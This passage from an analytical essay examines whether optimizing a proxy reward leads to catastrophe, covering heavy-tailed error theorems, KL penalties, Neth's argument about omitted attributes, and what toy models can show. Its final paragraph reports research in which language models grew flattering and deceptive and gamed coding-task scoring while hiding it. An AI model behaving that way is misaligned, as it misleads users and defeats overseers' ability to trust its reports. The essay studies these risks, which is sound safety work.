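If true utility V is standard normal and the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the gain in V has fallen to 0.1 standard deviations at a threshold of 30, which about one outcome in 24,000 passes. Selecting the same share of outcomes with a perfect measure would give a gain of more than 4 standard deviations. Selection this strong is feasible, since Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 samples in their experiment.

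If every error were a tenth as large, the gain at the same threshold would still be 0.1, but only about one outcome in 24 million would pass. The share that passes is proportional to the cube of the errors' size, so cutting errors by a factor of 10 makes the limit 1,000 times harder to reach. A more accurate proxy doesn't change the limit in Theorem 5, but it can make the limit impossible for a developer to reach by sampling.

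Under some kinds of dependence between proxy error and true utility, it takes much more optimization to approach the limit. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction, for example, the harm grows without bound but extremely slowly.

### When the starting level is a disaster

Alex_Altair objected that returning to the starting level is no catastrophe. Kwa explained that the name echoed "catastrophic forgetting", but he also argued that the seriousness of this outcome depends on what the base policy can do. He thought Alex_Altair was picturing a random policy as an agent too weak to do significant harm, so that people could go about their lives.

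If a company trains a language model and then tries to align it (make it do what people want), no gain in true value means the model is no better aligned than before. Kwa called this a bad outcome for the company. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, might be able to do almost anything, and its base policy might amount to putting the world irreversibly into a random state. Kwa called this a global catastrophe.

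This answers the objection but changes what Theorem 5 contributes to the argument. If running the base policy would cause a catastrophe, the danger exists before anyone optimizes a proxy, and the theorem describes a safety measure that fails to remove it. The catastrophe then follows from the assumption about the base policy, which needs a separate argument.

That assumption doesn't fit language models very well. Their base policies imitate human text, most of which is harmless. If the optimization itself gives a system dangerous abilities, its dangerous outputs will be ones the base policy almost never produced. The base policy's average utility is then a poor guide to how the trained system will behave.

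Even if the average output looks harmless and optimization makes no single output more dangerous, wide deployment can still lead to a disaster. Suppose one plan in a million from the base policy would cause huge, irreversible damage. If error is independent of true value, selection can't make such plans more common. But if people carry out a million of the selected plans, the chance that at least one is disastrous is 63%.

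Misplaced trust could also lead to catastrophe. Suppose a developer will switch on a powerful system only if she has a safety plan with an excellent rating. Strong selection on a proxy with heavy-tailed errors will find such a plan, but it may be no better than a random one. If the plan fails, optimization will have caused a disaster without lowering the average quality of the plans, because she would otherwise have left the system off. To assess this risk, we have to compare the result with leaving the system off, and the theorems don't include that comparison.

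### Neth's argument against maximizing proxies

Neth, a philosopher, argues that maximizing a proxy is bad without assuming anything about tails or independence. His argument has two premises:

1. Maximizing the proxy drives every attribute it omits to its minimum.
2. It is bad if every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

The first premise is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about shared resources. Neth offers two conditions that would support the second premise. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, requires that in every state with the highest feasible true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best outcome. Under the stronger one, Actual Balance, described earlier, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it began.

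To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy represents only some of these people, and the best settlement for the whole group is unlikely to leave the unrepresented people with nothing.

Both conditions also assume less about value than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which can be incomplete. So someone who doubts that a numerical scale can measure how good the world is can still accept the argument.

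Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the best feasible true value minus the true value reached by maximizing the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true value at the start minus the true value reached by maximizing the proxy. In his example with two attributes, the best feasible total is 6.64, and maximizing the proxy gives 4.25. The ideal loss is therefore 2.39, so finding and maximizing the true value would be worthwhile if doing so used up less than 2.39 in value. The actual loss is 1.75 from a start at (3, 3), but from a start at (2, 2) it is −0.25, a small gain.

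Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to apply decision theory. A utility function that captures everything we care about is too complicated to write down, and one we can write down leaves things out, so maximizing it eventually does harm. He thinks the problem is especially relevant to AI, because developers often optimize heavily and deploy systems on a very large scale.

He considers several possible solutions. One is to require only that a system's preferences be coherent, so that it maximizes some utility function without anyone having to specify one. But a coherent system could still kill everyone. Another, which he calls "chill optimization", is to stop when things start getting worse and look for a better proxy. This works only if people can tell that true value is falling, and the effects may be delayed or have other causes. It also requires an AI system that lets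 people switch it off.

A better reply to the argument is that some attributes help raise the proxy even though the proxy doesn't count them. Suppose a system divides 10 units of resources between machines and workers' health. Output is the square root of the product of the two amounts, and the proxy counts only output. To maximize output, the system puts 5 units into each, because sick workers produce less. Health ends up well above its minimum. If true value is output plus health, this split gives 10, while the best possible split gives about 12.1. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that raising any attribute always uses up resources, whereas here better health at first makes more output possible.

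This reply holds only as long as the system needs people. If machines can do all the work, output no longer depends on workers' health, and maximizing output leaves nothing for health. The argument may therefore apply better to very capable AI systems than to present-day institutions, which depend on people's cooperation.

Even then, Actual Balance guarantees only that the world ends up worse than it began, perhaps by very little. For a catastrophe, the proxy must omit something essential, such as a habitable climate, and the system must control enough of the world to drive that essential thing to a deadly minimum. Neth acknowledges that a lack of control might prevent the failure, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that. His results also concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

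### What a simple model can show

*Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018), by Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann, distinguishes toy models, which leave out most of reality, by whether they belong to a well-confirmed theory. A model of the sun and a single planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, which we can also use to calculate how much the missing planets matter. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people who want only a modest share of neighbours like themselves end up in separate neighbourhoods, does not belong to such a theory. It can show how segregation could arise, but not that it arises this way in any real city.

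Theorem 5 is a model of this second kind, because there is no well-confirmed theory of how proxy errors are distributed. It shows a way that strong optimization could fail. A plausible model doesn't automatically produce this failure. With simple random noise, for example, more optimization usually still helps. The post *Constructing Goodhart* tries to build a model in which optimizing something close to the real goal is worse than not optimizing at all, and describes the task as "surprisingly non-trivial".

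Corollary 1 is closer to practice, because developers subtract a KL penalty from the score they maximize. It proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a high score and a small KL divergence together don't guarantee any gain in true value. A developer who relies on the penalty as a safeguard therefore needs to supply a further reason to trust it. The corollary supports this conclusion without showing that failure is common, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee.

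In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins proposed learning more from unrealistic models by comparing several of them. He argued that if models with different simplifications lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence.

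*Robustness Analysis* (2006), by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, describes a more careful procedure. Researchers look for a result that many models share, then for the common structure that produces it. They conclude that if a real system has this structure, the result will follow unless something else interferes. In many models of predators and prey, for example, a poison that kills both makes the prey relatively more common. Researchers still have to observe a particular ecosystem to learn whether it has the right structure.

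Theorem 5's conclusion that strong selection yields no gain isn't robust in this sense, because some kinds of dependence produce a gain and others a loss. The independent models are also fairly similar, since threshold selection and best-of-N both reweight a fixed collection of outcomes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model works differently, but its result is also different, since true value sometimes ends below its starting level.

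These models support the weaker claim that a proxy can be accurate for ordinary outcomes and still be a poor guide to the outcomes that strong optimization produces. In each model, optimization leads to outcomes that were rare or absent when people could have checked the proxy. This is a reason to check proxies at high scores and to be cautious where that is impossible, but it doesn't imply that the outcomes will be catastrophic.

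Showing that a catastrophe is likely would require knowing how often powerful systems meet all the premises, which no theorem can establish. Observations of real systems are more relevant. Neth cites research in which language models became flattering and deceptive because users liked such answers, and in which models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding and other problems and hid this. This evidence doesn't depend on assumptions about tails or independence. It shows that optimizing a proxy can produce behaviour people don't want, but that behaviour is far short of a catastrophe.
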